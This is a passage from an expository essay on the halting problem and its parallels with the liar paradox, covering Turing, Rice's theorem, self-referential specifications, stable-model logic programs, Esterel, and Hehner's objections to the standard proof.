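Strachey concluded in his letter that the function T cannot exist. A blog post by egdaylight recounts a reply from H. G. ApSimon in the same journal, dated 27 August 1965. ApSimon argued that Strachey had also assumed, without saying so, that P is a program, so the contradiction shows only that T does not exist or that P is not a program. ApSimon chose the second option, reasoning that every program either terminates or doesn't, so T has a value for every program, even if nobody knows some of the values.

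In modern terms, ApSimon rejected assumption 1 but still accepted that the function exists. This weaker conclusion is enough for the halting theorem, which is about programs. The blog post also says that Strachey should have concluded that T is not computable. Hehner disagrees because he thinks the specification of *halts* is itself inconsistent.

Rejecting assumption 1 doesn't always avoid the contradiction. If *halts* is an oracle rather than a program, but programs can call it and it must be right about the programs that do, *twist* still produces the contradiction. An oracle that only has to be right about ordinary programs, which don't call it, avoids the contradiction because *twist* isn't one of them.

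#### Turing's own proof

Many textbooks credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) that the 1936 paper never mentions halting and contains no argument like *twist*. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He asked whether a machine is "circle-free", meaning that it prints infinitely many digits, which is strictly harder to decide than halting. He also proved that no machine can determine whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem.

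Hamkins and Nenu found the familiar self-referential argument in a 1952 book by Kleene, and the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it is reasonable to credit Turing, with some qualification, because he supplied the machines, the numbering of programs and the proofs about closely related problems.

Turing's contradiction comes from a machine that has to copy its own output, not from one that does the opposite of a prediction. He supposed that some machine could recognise the circle-free machines, and used it to build a machine H that goes through them in order and copies one digit from each. When H reaches itself in the list, it has to copy a digit it has not yet printed. To find that digit, it must calculate its own output up to that point, which leads it back to the same instruction. H gets stuck and prints only finitely many digits, although the construction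 guaranteed that it would print infinitely many.

### Matching twist with the liar

The version of *twist* without inputs is the easiest to compare with the liar sentence L, "L is not true". Each line in the table has the same role in both arguments:

| Role | Liar sentence | twist |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is L true? | Does *twist* halt? |
| What reports the answer | the predicate Tr, "is true" | the test *halts* |
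| Name used | ⌜L⌝ | 'twist' |
| General principle | T-schema: Tr⌜A⌝ ↔ A, for every sentence A | Correctness: halts(p) = yes ↔ p halts, for every program p |
| Only two cases | L is true or L is not true | *halts* returns "yes" or "no" |
| Reversal | negation | loop if "yes", stop if "no" |
| How the item is built | L ↔ not Tr⌜L⌝ | *twist* halts ↔ halts('twist') = no |
| Principle applied to the item | Tr⌜L⌝ ↔ L | halts('twist') = yes ↔ *twist* halts |
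| Result | Tr⌜L⌝ ↔ not Tr⌜L⌝ | halts('twist') = yes ↔ halts('twist') = no |

The two halves of the T-schema also have counterparts in the halting argument. Release, the step from "A is true" to A, matches the requirement that every "yes" from *halts* be correct. Capture, the step from A to "A is true", matches the requirement that *halts* return "yes" for every program that halts. A test meets the second requirement if it always answers and never wrongly returns "no".

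Anyone who accepts every line in the left-hand column can copy the reasoning into the right-hand column step by step, so the comparison is more than a loose analogy. The table leaves out what happens when real code replaces the supposed test.

### Four candidate deciders

Here is *twist* in Python, with a loop in place of the call to itself:

```
def twist():
    if halts("twist"):
        while True:
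            pass
```

There are many ways to write *halts*. These are four of them:

```
# Candidate 1: always yes
def halts(p):
    return True

# Candidate 2: always no
def halts(p):
    return False

# Candidate 3: simulate 1,000 steps, then give up
def halts(p):
    return stops_within(p, 1000)

# Candidate 4: simulate without a limit
def halts(p):
    simulate(p)
    return True
```

The helper *stops_within* simulates a program for at most the given number of steps and reports whether it stopped. The helper *simulate* runs the program until it stops, however long that takes.

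With candidate 1, *twist* receives "yes" and loops forever. With candidate 2, it receives "no" and stops at once. Both answers are wrong.

Candidate 3 looks more promising because it examines what the program does. *twist* calls *halts*, which starts to simulate *twist*. The simulated *twist* first calls *halts*, which starts another simulation of *twist*, and so on. Suppose simulating one step takes ten steps. Then the 1,000 steps of the outer simulation cover about 100 steps of the next simulation, 10 steps of the one inside that and 1 step of the one after. None of the simulated copies gets an answer before the outer simulation reaches its limit and returns "no", so the real *twist* stops.

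So *twist* does halt, but only after the candidate has reached its step limit. Raising the limit to a million steps doesn't change this, because *twist* can't halt until the whole simulation finishes, so its own running time grows with the limit.

The limit could also depend on the program under test. If a program calculates the limit, the same trace shows that the limit is too low for the *twist* built from it. A sufficient limit does exist for each program length. It is the largest number of steps that any halting program of that length takes, which *computability and complexity* describes as a version of the Busy Beaver function that counts steps. A program still running after that many steps will never halt. No program can calculate this number for every length, because that would turn candidate 3 into a decider.

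Candidate 4 never stops a simulation early. *twist* calls *halts*, which simulates *twist*, which calls *halts* again, and no level ever finishes. *twist* runs forever, so the right answer is "no", but the candidate never returns it.

Each candidate produces a different *twist*, because the code of *halts* is part of the program that calls it. We can therefore test every candidate on all four versions, renaming the functions to keep them apart:

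| | twist from 1 (runs forever) | twist from 2 (stops) | twist from 3 (stops after 1,000 steps) | twist from 4 (runs forever) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1: always yes | **wrong** | right | right | wrong |
| Candidate 2: always no | right | **wrong** | wrong | right |
| Candidate 3: 1,000 steps | right | right | **wrong** | right |
| Candidate 4: no limit | no answer | right | right | **no answer** |

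Every candidate fails on the diagonal, where it is tested on the *twist* built from it. Candidate 3 is right about the other three twists. Every column contains at least one right answer, so for each of the four programs, another short program correctly predicts whether it halts or runs forever.

The halting proof therefore gives a method for constructing a different counterexample to each proposed decider, not a single program on which they all fail. The liar paradox, by contrast, needs only one sentence, L, and calling it either true or false leads to a contradiction.

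Candidate 4 also shows a weakness in the comparison. It returns "yes" exactly when a program halts, so it satisfies the counterparts of both release and capture. These two rules are enough for a contradiction in the liar argument, but not here, because *twist* stops only if it receives an actual "no", and candidate 4 never returns one.

In this respect *twist* resembles "This sentence is false", which stops being paradoxical if it can be neither true nor false. To copy "This sentence is not true", which stays paradoxical even then, a programmer would need an instruction such as "stop if no answer ever comes". No program can carry out that instruction in general, because however long it waits, an answer might still come. "Not yes" means the same as "no" only if *halts* always answers.

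### Why one is a paradox and the other a refutation

The two derivations have the same steps, so the difference between them must come from their premises. Weber, in *Paradoxes and Inconsistent Mathematics*, lists the T-schema among the things we seem to know for certain, along with the fact that sometimes it rains and sometimes it doesn't. People use release and capture whenever they agree that something is true and then act on it.

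The halting proof does not require us to believe that *halts* exists. A programmer can check that the language has loops and conditionals by writing some, but nobody has ever had a working *halts*, so its existence is the obvious assumption to drop.

The village barber is a closer match for the halting proof. His rule is that, for every man x in the village:

the barber shaves x ↔ x does not shave x

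When x is the barber himself, the rule has the same form as the last line of the comparison with *twist*. Quine calls the puzzle a *veridical* paradox, meaning that its conclusion sounds absurd at first but is true. Here the conclusion is that no village has such a barber. The halting theorem also fits this description well. It is surprising that no program can do a task so simple to describe, but the proof gives us good reason to accept it.

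Quine also explains why Russell's paradox felt so much worse than the barber paradox, although the two have the same form. People had strongly presumed that the class of all classes that are not members of themselves exists, but not that the barber does. Whether a contradiction counts as a refutation therefore depends partly on what people already believed. Quine accepts this, and expects that later generations may see Russell's paradox as an ordinary proof that this class does not exist.

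By this standard, the halting theorem was probably more disturbing in the 1930s than it is now. According to *The Halting Problem*, an explanation on the University of Waterloo's website, mathematicians at the start of the 20th century believed they would eventually find a method for answering any question they could express in logic. A halting decider would have been one such method. Without it, mathematicians had to give up an ambition but could keep reasoning as before, whereas giving up the T-schema would change what we mean by "true".

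Yanofsky (2016) explains the difference another way in *Paradoxes, Contradictions, and the Limits of Science*. He argues that the physical world contains no contradictions, so the barber's village and a computer that solves the halting problem cannot exist. Human thought and language do contain contradictions, which people can often ignore, so the liar sentence can exist. His account of the halting proof is less convincing. He attributes the contradiction to computers being unable to give wrong answers, but Candidates 1, 2 and 3 all follow their instructions exactly and give wrong answers about *twist*. The contradiction arises only if we also assume that *halts* is correct.

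The liar argument can also serve as a refutation. Suppose a consistent theory of arithmetic contained a formula Tr and proved the T-schema for Tr for every sentence in its own language. By the diagonal lemma, the theory would prove some sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", and would then contradict itself. So no consistent theory of this kind contains such a formula. This is a form of Tarski's theorem on truth, and Higuchi proves it in a few lines. The reasoning is the same as in the liar paradox, but here Tr is a formula we only assumed exists, like *halts*. Dropping that assumption removes the contradiction from arithmetic but leaves open how to treat the word "true" in English.

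### Other properties and Rice's theorem

Nothing in the construction depends on halting in particular. Hehner gives a procedure that reverses a prediction about what it prints. In Python, with *prints_A* standing for the prediction, it looks like this:

```
def twist1():
    if prints_A("twist1"):
        print("B")
    else:
        print("A")
```

If we replace the condition with *true*, the procedure prints B, so the condition should be *false*. If we replace it with *false*, the procedure prints A, so the condition should be *true*. The procedure halts in both cases, so the only question is which letter it prints.

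The obvious way to test whether a program prints A is to run it until it halts and then look at what it printed. This works for every program that halts. But if *twist1* uses this test on itself, the test runs *twist1*, which starts the test again, and nothing is ever printed. So *twist1* never halts with this test as its condition, although it always halts when the condition is *true* or *false*.

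Hehner also applies the argument to "calumation", a word he made up. He supposes that one procedure calumates and another does not, then writes a procedure that calumates if and only if the test predicts that it won't. He takes this as evidence that the argument has nothing to do with computability, since it seems to prove that a meaningless property is incomputable. But the example could also show how general the argument is. The argument uses only the fact that some programs have the property and others lack it, so "calumates" works like a variable for any suitable property. If the word has no meaning, no prediction about it can be right or wrong, so the argument has nothing to refute.

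H. G. Rice published the general result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, meaning which inputs make it halt and what it returns for them. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no decider can determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof is another *twist*:

1. Suppose that D decides the property. Choose a program a that has it and a program b that lacks it.
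2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program t that applies D to its own text. If D returns "yes", t runs b on its input. If D returns "no", t runs a on its input.
3. If D returns "yes", then t computes the same function as b, so t lacks the property. If D returns "no", then t computes the same function as a, so t has it. D is wrong about t either way.

Step 3 requires the property to depend only on the function a program computes. The programs t and b return the same results, although their texts and running times differ. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, many of which are easy to decide. Higuchi gives the example of whether the text contains a particular character.

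Hehner's summary of the result is too broad because he applies it to every nontrivial property of a program's execution. "Takes more than 100 steps" is a nontrivial property, since some programs have it and others don't. A decider for it only has to simulate the program for 100 steps and check whether it has finished. Suppose a contrary procedure consults this decider about itself and plans to stop immediately if the answer is "more than 100". By the time it receives that answer, it has already used more than 100 steps, so it cannot make the answer wrong, as it could with a prediction about its final result.

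Rice's theorem applies to the question of whether a program returns 0 for every input. Higuchi connects this question directly to halting. Given a program e and an input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs e on x, and returns 0 if that run ends. The new program always returns 0 if e halts on x, and otherwise never returns. A decider for "always returns 0" would therefore decide halting.

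The same method can show that some questions outside the scope of Rice's theorem are undecidable. One example in *The Halting Problem* is whether a program will ever execute line 26. The answer depends on how the program's text is laid out, so it can differ between two programs that compute the same function. But for any program p, we can write another that runs p just before line 26 and has no other way to reach that line. The new program executes line 26 exactly when p halts, so no decider exists for this question either.

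## Counting the answers a self-referential specification allows

The equation L = (L = false) has no solution, and two checks confirm it, one with L true and one with L false. The same method works for any finite group of sentences about one another's truth:

1. Give each sentence a name.
2. Write one equation for each sentence, with its name on the left and its claim on the right.
3. List every way of making the sentences true or false. For n sentences there are 2ⁿ ways, because each extra sentence doubles the number.
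4. Count the assignments that satisfy all the equations at once.

If no assignment works, the specification is inconsistent. If several work, it is underdetermined. If exactly one works, the specification determines the value of every sentence.

Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, cites several logicians who replace self-referential sentences with equations in this way, and he agrees that the equations keep the essential content of the paradoxes. An assignment of truth values that satisfies every equation is a fixed point, because recomputing each sentence's value from the right-hand side of its equation leaves it unchanged. Gadouleau (2023), in *Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices*, calls a group of sentences with no fixed point a paradox and a group with several a *hypodox*.

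The method uses only the values true and false, so a count of zero doesn't rule out giving a sentence some third status.

### Sentences about their own truth

A single sentence needs only two checks:

| Sentence | Equation | Does "true" work? | Does "false" work? | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" (liar) | x = not x | no | no | 0 |
| "This sentence is true" (truth-teller) | x = x | yes | yes | 2 |
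| "This sentence is true or not true" | x = (x or not x) | yes | no | 1 |
| "This sentence is true and not true" | x = (x and not x) | no | yes | 1 |

These rows cover every sentence whose truth depends only on its own truth value, because the right-hand side can only swap the two values, keep them, always give "true", or always give "false".

Kripke (1975) concludes in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that any truth value we give the truth-teller is arbitrary. This makes it stranger than an ordinary underdetermined specification. A programmer who needs a number above 5 can just pick 6, but someone who asks whether the truth-teller is true wants a fact, and nothing outside the sentence bears on the question.

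Kripke also discusses "Either this sentence or its negation is true", a close relative of the sentence in the third row. Kripke's sentence can be true but never false, so the count is one. He calls it *ungrounded* because anyone who tries to work out its value keeps coming back to the same sentence and never reaches one that doesn't mention truth. We find the answer by ruling out the alternative, not by tracing it back to independent facts. Some programming systems reject answers that can be found only by elimination.

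### The postcard and other rings

The postcard paradox has two sentences. The front calls the back true, and the back calls the front false, so the equations are F = B and B = not F. There are four assignments:

| F | B | F = B? | B = not F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | no |
| true | false | no | yes |
| false | true | no | yes |
| false | false | yes | no |

Each of the four assignments satisfies exactly one of the two equations, so none satisfies both. Neither sentence would create a paradox if the other side of the card were blank or had an ordinary statement on it.

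If we follow the claims around the card instead, each sentence keeps switching between true and false. *Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) compares this cycle with two other pairs of sentences. In the first pair, each sentence calls the other true, so both are true or both are false. In the second, each calls the other false, so exactly one is true, and it can be either. Each pair has two solutions, and following the claims around never changes the starting value.

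The results fit a general rule. Take a ring of n sentences S₁, S₂, ..., Sₙ, where each calls the next one true or false, and Sₙ does the same to S₁. If the number of "false" links is odd, the ring has no solution. If it is even, the ring has exactly two. The proof follows the claims around the ring once:

1. Choose a value for S₁.
2. The equation for S₁ now fixes S₂. If S₁ calls S₂ true, they have the same value. If S₁ calls S₂ false, they have opposite values.
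3. Continue in the same way. Each "true" link keeps the value and each "false" link flips it, until the last link gives a value for S₁.
4. With an even number of flips, this is the value we chose, so every equation holds. Both starting values work, and each fixes all the others, so there are exactly two solutions.
5. With an odd number of flips, it is the opposite of the value we chose. Neither starting value works, so there is no solution.

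In a ring of sentences, each sentence calls the next one true or false, and the last refers back to the first. The liar is a ring of one sentence that calls itself false, and the truth-teller is a ring of one sentence that calls itself true. If three people in a ring each call the next one a liar, there is no consistent way to assign true and false to their statements, but with four people there are two. A ring never has exactly one consistent assignment, because swapping true and false throughout gives another.

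Abramsky points out that removing any one equation from a liar cycle of any length leaves the rest consistent. So no single sentence is at fault, and we can't find the problem by inspecting the sentences one at a time.

### Larger networks

A sentence can make claims about several others, so most groups of sentences are not simple rings. *On abstract F-systems* (2020), a study of networks in which sentences call other sentences false, proves that such a network is paradoxical if it contains an odd ring whose members each make a claim about only one sentence. It doesn't matter how many sentences outside the ring make claims about its members.

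Adding a claim to one member of the ring can remove the paradox. Suppose A reads "B is false and D is false", B reads "C is false", C reads "A is false", and D reads "Snow is white". A, B and C form an odd ring. But D is true, so A is false, which makes C true and B false. This is the only assignment that satisfies all the equations.

A finite network with no cycles has exactly one solution. This follows from a theorem by François Robert about networks whose parts repeatedly update one another. Gadouleau describes an extension called the feedback bound. If removing k sentences would break every cycle, the network has at most 2ᵏ solutions, because the values of those k sentences determine all the others.

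The feedback bound also saves work. A specification with 30 results has more than a billion possible assignments. If all its cycles pass through two of those results, we only have to try four combinations for that pair, calculate the other 28 results each time, and check whether the pair's values satisfy their own equations.

### Curry's sentence

Curry's sentence, named after the logician Haskell Curry, is "If this sentence is true, then F", where F can be any statement. Classical logic reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. The equation is therefore

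C = (not C or F)

If F is false, as with "1 = 0", the right-hand side reduces to "not C". This is the liar equation, and neither of the two possible truth values of C solves it. If F is true, as with "1 = 1", the right-hand side is true whatever C is, so C must be true and one of the two values is a solution.

The sentence is famous because it seems to prove F:

1. Suppose C is true.
2. Then its claim holds, so if C is true, F is true.
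3. Steps 1 and 2 together give F.
4. We have therefore shown, without supposing anything, that if C is true then F is true.
5. But that is exactly what C claims, so C is true.
6. By steps 4 and 5, F is true.

Nothing in the argument depends on F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same steps would prove that Santa Claus exists.

We can find the error by counting solutions. Suppose we treat F as a second unknown with no equation of its own. Of the four assignments, only the one with both C and F true satisfies the equation for C. The equation therefore seems to make F true, although whether Santa Claus exists doesn't depend on how we define C. If we add the equation F = false, no solution remains. The argument relies on the unstated assumption that C has a truth value that satisfies its equation, which is possible only when F is true.

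We should write down the known facts as equations before we count the answers. If a self-referential sentence seems to settle an unrelated question, we have probably left out a fact.

The count applies only when "if A then B" means "not A, or B". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Curry's paradox matters most for conditionals with a stronger meaning. For those, knowing whether A and B are true may not tell us whether "if A then B" is true, so we cannot write the equation.

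### When facts change the count

*A Calculus of Inconsistency I* includes an example called the contingent liar: "Max has the three of clubs and this proposition is false." If M stands for the claim about Max, the equation is

P = (M and not P)

If Max doesn't have the card, P is false, and the count is one. If he does, the equation becomes P = not P, and the count is zero. We have to look at Max's hand to know which case we are in, because we can't work it out from the sentence alone.

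Kripke shows that ordinary political talk carries the same risk. Jones says "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" and says nothing else about Watergate. One of Nixon's own assertions is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". Let J and N stand for these two sentences, so that N = J. The equation for J depends on Nixon's other assertions. Suppose there are 18 of them:

| Nixon's other assertions | Equation for J | Solutions |
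|---|---|---|
| 8 false, 10 true | J = false | 1 (both false) |
| 9 false, 9 true | J = not N | 0 |
| 10 false, 8 true | J = true | 1 (both true) |

In the middle row, N determines whether most of the assertions are false, and the two men have unknowingly produced the postcard paradox. Kripke concludes that no test of grammar or meaning can separate paradoxical sentences from the rest, because the same sentence can be paradoxical or harmless depending on what other people have said.

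Even experts on paradox can fail to recognize one. Kripke retells a story in which Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever told. But if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was true exactly when it was false.

Facts can also remove an ambiguity. Suppose Dean and Nixon each say that everything the other says about Watergate is false. If neither says anything else about it, their claims form a ring with two "false" links, which has two solutions. But if Dean has also said something true about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim is true, and only one solution remains.

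Self-reference can be accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Charles Parsons in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101.

For a program, the facts include the inputs, the settings and the other programs it consults, so we have to count the answers separately for each combination of these. A specification that has one answer in every test may still have none for an untested combination that comes up in use.

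### Predictions about procedures

For a procedure that consults *halts* about itself, the unknown is the answer that *halts* should give. Let h be true if the answer is "it stops". For *twist*, the equation is h = not h. Hehner also describes a procedure called *straight*, which loops only if *halts* predicts that it won't stop. Here is a version without inputs:

```
def straight():
    if not halts("straight"):
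        while True:
            pass
```

*Straight* stops if *halts* returns "yes" and runs forever if *halts* returns "no", so either answer is correct. Its equation is h = h, so it is the counterpart of the truth-teller. *Stop* and *go* have the equations h = true and h = false, so the four procedures have the same four types of equation as the sentences in the first table.

Hehner thinks *straight* shows another fault in the specification of *halts*. The specification seems to allow exactly one answer about each procedure, but it allows none about *twist* and two about *straight*. He also counts two answers for a sentence that asserts its own provability, but Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that only one is right.

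The four candidate deciders that failed on *twist* do better here:

| Code for *halts* | Its answer about *straight* | What *straight* does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | stops | right |
| Always no | no | runs forever | right |
| Simulate 1,000 steps | no | runs forever | right |
| Simulate without a limit | none | runs forever | no answer |

"Yes" and "no" can both be right because, as with *twist*, each version of *halts* produces a different program. Once a programmer has written *halts*, *straight* has only one behaviour. The count of two answers applies before then, when we have only the specification.

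The ring rule works for procedures too. Suppose *front* loops if *halts* predicts that *back* will run forever, and *back* loops if *halts* predicts that *front* will stop:

```
def front():
    if not halts("back"):
        while True:
            pass

def back():
    if halts("front"):
        while True:
            pass
```

Correct answers f and b would have to satisfy f = b and b = not f. These are the postcard equations, so no pair of answers is correct, although neither procedure refers to itself.

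### Logic programs with stable models

In some programming systems, specifications with no answer or several answers are part of everyday work. A logic program is a list of rules such as "p if q and not r". A solver looks for a *model*, meaning a set of statements to treat as true while treating all others as false. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined *stable models* in 1988, and solvers for answer set programming still use them. To test whether a set M is a stable model:

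1. Delete every rule with a condition "not x" where x belongs to M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the rules that are left.
3. Starting with no statements, derive everything that follows from these simplified rules.
4. M is stable if the result is exactly M.

The program whose only rule is "p if not p" has no stable model, just as the liar has no solution. If M is empty, step 2 leaves the unconditional rule "p", so the result is {p}. If M is {p}, step 1 deletes the rule, so the result is empty. The result differs from M in both cases, so neither set is stable.

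The pair of rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two stable models, {p} and {q}. With M = {p}, step 1 deletes the rule for q and step 2 turns the other rule into "p", so the result is {p} again. The same reasoning applies to {q}. The empty set yields {p, q}, and {p, q} yields the empty set, so neither is stable.

But the parallel doesn't hold for "p if p". If M is {p}, the rule stays the same, and step 3 could derive p only from p itself. The result is empty, so {p} isn't stable. The empty set is the only stable model.

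| Rules | Equations | Solutions of the equations | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| p if not p | p = not p | 0 | 0 |
| p if not q; q if not p | p = not q; q = not p | 2 | 2 |
| p if p | p = p | 2 | 1 |

Stable models must be minimal, meaning that every true statement needs a derivation that doesn't start from the statement itself. The truth-teller has no such derivation, so it counts as false. This convention makes sense for a program, where a statement without evidence should usually fail, but it settles the truth-teller's value by adding a requirement that isn't in the equation p = p.

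Programmers use both the inconsistent and underdetermined patterns on purpose. To colour a map, they write rules like the pair above that leave each country's colour open, and each stable model is one way of colouring the map. To exclude a situation r, they can add the rule "p if r and not p", where p is a new statement that no other rule can establish. This is the contingent liar with r in place of Max's card. Any model containing r leads to a contradiction, so the solver returns only models without r.

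### Signals in Esterel

Esterel is a language for programming controllers, which react to their inputs at each tick of a clock. Its programs communicate through signals. At each tick, a signal is present if the program emits it and absent otherwise, and every part of the program sees the same status at once. Programmers can therefore write a liar in one line:

```
present O else emit O end
```

The program emits O exactly when O is absent. Neither status is consistent, because if O is present, nothing emitted it, and if O is absent, the program emits it. Replacing "else" with "then" gives a truth-teller, which emits O exactly when O is present, so both statuses are consistent.

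A controller needs exactly one reaction to each input, so the compiler has to reject both programs. Version 4 of the Esterel compiler did this by rejecting every program in which a signal depended on itself within one tick. Users found the rule too strict. For example, signal A may depend on B when a button is pressed, and B may depend on A when it isn't. The source code then contains a cycle, but the cycle never occurs when the program runs.

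Version 5 accepts such cycles. It starts with the known inputs and repeatedly works out what the program must do and what it cannot do. The compiler marks a signal present once it has shown that the program must emit it, and absent once it has shown that the program cannot. It never assumes a status to test whether that status is consistent. With the liar and the truth-teller, its analysis stops at the test of O, so it rejects both for the same reason, even though they allow different numbers of answers.

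The version 5 compiler also rejects some programs with exactly one solution. One such program emits O if O is present and also emits O if O is absent. O can only be present, just as "This sentence is true or not true" can only be true, but the compiler would have to determine the status of O before it could reach either instruction.

A stranger example has two parts that run in parallel. One emits A only if A is present. The other does nothing if A is absent, but if A is present, it emits B only if B is absent. The equations are

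A = A
B = (A and not B)

If A is present, B is a liar. If A is absent, B is also absent and both equations hold. The specification combines a truth-teller with a contingent liar and has exactly one solution, in which A is absent only because its presence would cause a contradiction. No programmer would expect an instruction to affect an earlier test in this way, so the compiler rejects the program.

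The stricter rule has a physical basis. A compiler can translate each Esterel program into an electronic circuit, and version 5 accepts exactly those programs whose circuits always settle, whatever the delays in their wires and gates. A signal that feeds into its own negation can keep switching, and a signal that feeds directly into itself can hold either value. A circuit whose equations have only one solution can also fail to settle if computing that solution requires already having it.

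### The cost of the search

Trying every assignment soon becomes impractical. With 300 sentences, the number of assignments exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better methods skip most of the assignments, but no known method is fast in every case.

Deciding whether a logic program has a stable model is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can check a proposed model quickly, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, including ones in scheduling and circuit design. Kästner, in *Embedded Systems*, gives the same classification for checking an Esterel program by trying every possible status of its signals.

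The truth-teller and the contingent liar show where the difficulty comes from. A standard NP-complete problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables x₁, ..., xₙ makes a formula φ true. We can turn any such problem into a self-referential specification by making each variable a truth-teller and adding one more sentence:

x₁ = x₁, ..., xₙ = xₙ
P = (φ is false and P is false)

Each truth-teller can take either value. If those values make φ true, then P is false and every equation holds. If they make φ false, P becomes a liar, and no value of P satisfies its equation. The specification therefore has exactly as many solutions as there are ways to make φ true, so a fast test for paradox would also quickly determine whether any given formula can be made true.

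### Infinitely many cases

With infinitely many sentences, we can't list the assignments, and some rules that hold for finite groups fail. Yablo's sequence has no cycles between its sentences, but no assignment satisfies it. Gadouleau gives an example where the usual way of drawing dependencies fails. Translated into sentences, it is an endless list in which every entry reads "Infinitely many sentences in this list are true". Changing the value of one sentence never affects whether infinitely many are true, so by the finite definition no sentence depends on any other. Yet the list has two solutions, one with every sentence true and one with every sentence false.

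Even a single sentence can be too hard to count if it includes a claim about infinitely many cases. Take any program p and input x, and consider this sentence:

"p halts on x, and this sentence is false."

A program p halts on input x if it stops after some number of steps, and there are infinitely many numbers to consider. The sentence "p halts on x, and this sentence is false" is another contingent liar. It has no solution if p halts on x, and one solution, false, if p runs forever. A program that could count the solutions of every such sentence could therefore decide whether any program halts on a given input, so no such program exists. Running p will eventually show that the sentence is paradoxical if it is, but while p is still running, the sentence may have one solution or none.

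## Deciding what to blame: an inconsistent specification or an uncomputable function

The equation for *twist*, h = not h, has no solution, so no answer about *twist* satisfies the specification of *halts*. The textbook conclusion is that every program either halts or doesn't, but no program can determine which in every case. Hehner concludes instead that the specification is inconsistent, so there is no halting function, computable or not.

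### The contradiction without a program

The textbook proof assumes that somebody has programmed *halts*, derives a contradiction and rejects the assumption. Hehner points out that we can derive the contradiction without that assumption. He asks only what result the specification requires for *twist*, and neither "yes" nor "no" satisfies it.

Hehner, in *Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013), reaches the same contradiction in other settings. He lets programs call an oracle that reports on all programs, including those that call it. He then does without programs altogether and writes a specification d that mentions a mathematical function h:

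d = "if h(d) then loop forever, else stop"

The function h has to indicate whether a specification describes behaviour that ends. Neither answer is right for d, and the limits of computers can't explain why, since no computer is involved.

Hehner also parodies the textbook proof. He defines the "mimic" of a function as a function with the same results, which is really the same function. He assumes that the halting function has a mimic, derives the usual contradiction and concludes that halting is "not mimicable". This is absurd, and Hehner thinks the textbook proof makes the same mistake by attributing the contradiction to the program instead of the function that the program copies.

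Stoddart (2017), in *The Halting Paradox*, supports Hehner with an example that has only three programs. *Skip* does nothing and halts, *Loop* runs forever, and *S* asks a test H about itself and does the opposite:

S = if H(S) then Loop end

Stoddart tries to write out a table of what H should return. For *Skip* and *Loop* alone, the entries are true and false, and the existence of this table shows that the specification is consistent for those two programs. But no entry works for *S*, because *S* loops if its entry is true and halts if it is false. Stoddart concludes that H does not exist even as a concept.

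The example is powerful because the usual explanation, that halting is uncomputable, looks implausible for a set of three programs. Any programmer can write a table with three entries.

Hehner later narrowed his claim. On a web page also titled *The Halting Problem*, he explains that in his earliest paper on the subject he treated the halting function itself as inconsistently specified. In his more recent papers, he finds an inconsistency only in asking for a program that decides halting for all programs in its own language. He thinks a program in another language might succeed.

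Journals rejected several of Hehner's papers on halting. In his *History of my Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013), he quotes a referee who compared one of them to the work of "a bright high school student". He complains that such reviews never identified an error.

### Finished and unfinished programs

The usual reply is that *twist* is unfinished until *halts* has a body. It calls a function that nobody has written, so it has no behaviour for an answer to be right or wrong about. In full, the reply goes as follows:

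1. Consider only finished Pascal programs, in which every procedure has a body.
2. For any finished program p and any number n, we can run p for n steps and see whether it has stopped. Let h(p) be "yes" if p stops after some number of steps, and "no" otherwise.
3. This gives h exactly one value for each finished program. The definition doesn't mention *halts* or *twist*.
4. Now write any body for *halts*. This finishes *twist*, which then has one definite behaviour.
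5. As with the four candidate deciders, the body either returns the wrong answer about *twist* or never returns one. But h(twist) has a definite value either way.
6. So no body for *halts* computes h.

This argument shows, without reaching a contradiction, that each candidate program differs from h on at least one input, much as the changed diagonal of a table differs from every row.

The same reasoning fills the gap in Stoddart's table. What *S* does depends on the code of H, so the correct table depends on it too:

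| What H does when asked about *S* | What *S* does | Correct table for *Skip*, *Loop*, *S* |
|---|---|---|
| returns true | runs forever | true, false, false |
| returns false | halts | true, false, true |
| never returns | runs forever | true, false, false |

Every row has a correct table, and another program H′ could store it and be right about all three programs. S is a counterexample only to H. So Stoddart is right that his example doesn't show halting to be uncomputable, but it doesn't show that halting is inconsistent either. In a Turing-complete language, switching to H′ doesn't help, because the language also contains a program S′ that calls H′ and does the opposite of the result.

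Hehner agrees with the reply that "p stops within n steps" is consistently specified and computable, and the definition of h adds only "for some n". He also gives a direct proof much like the one above, which Jules Desharnais suggested to him, and says it avoids all but one of his objections. The remaining objection is that the language might include a halting oracle. The proof would then show that the oracle differs from the halting function, although by definition they agree. This contradiction is a good reason to think that no language can include an oracle for its own halting. Pascal has no such oracle, so the objection doesn't affect the proof about Pascal.

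In *Programs, Specifications, and Halting*, Hehner (2014) also challenges the claim that *twist* is unfinished. He describes a procedure *toobig* that prints "too big" if binexp(20) is greater than 20,000. The function *binexp* has no body yet, only a comment specifying that binexp(n) is 2 to the power n. A programmer can still work out that *toobig* will print "too big", because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Large software projects depend on this kind of reasoning, since people constantly call code they have never read. Hehner argues that we should work out the behaviour of *twist* in the same way, from the comment above *halts*.

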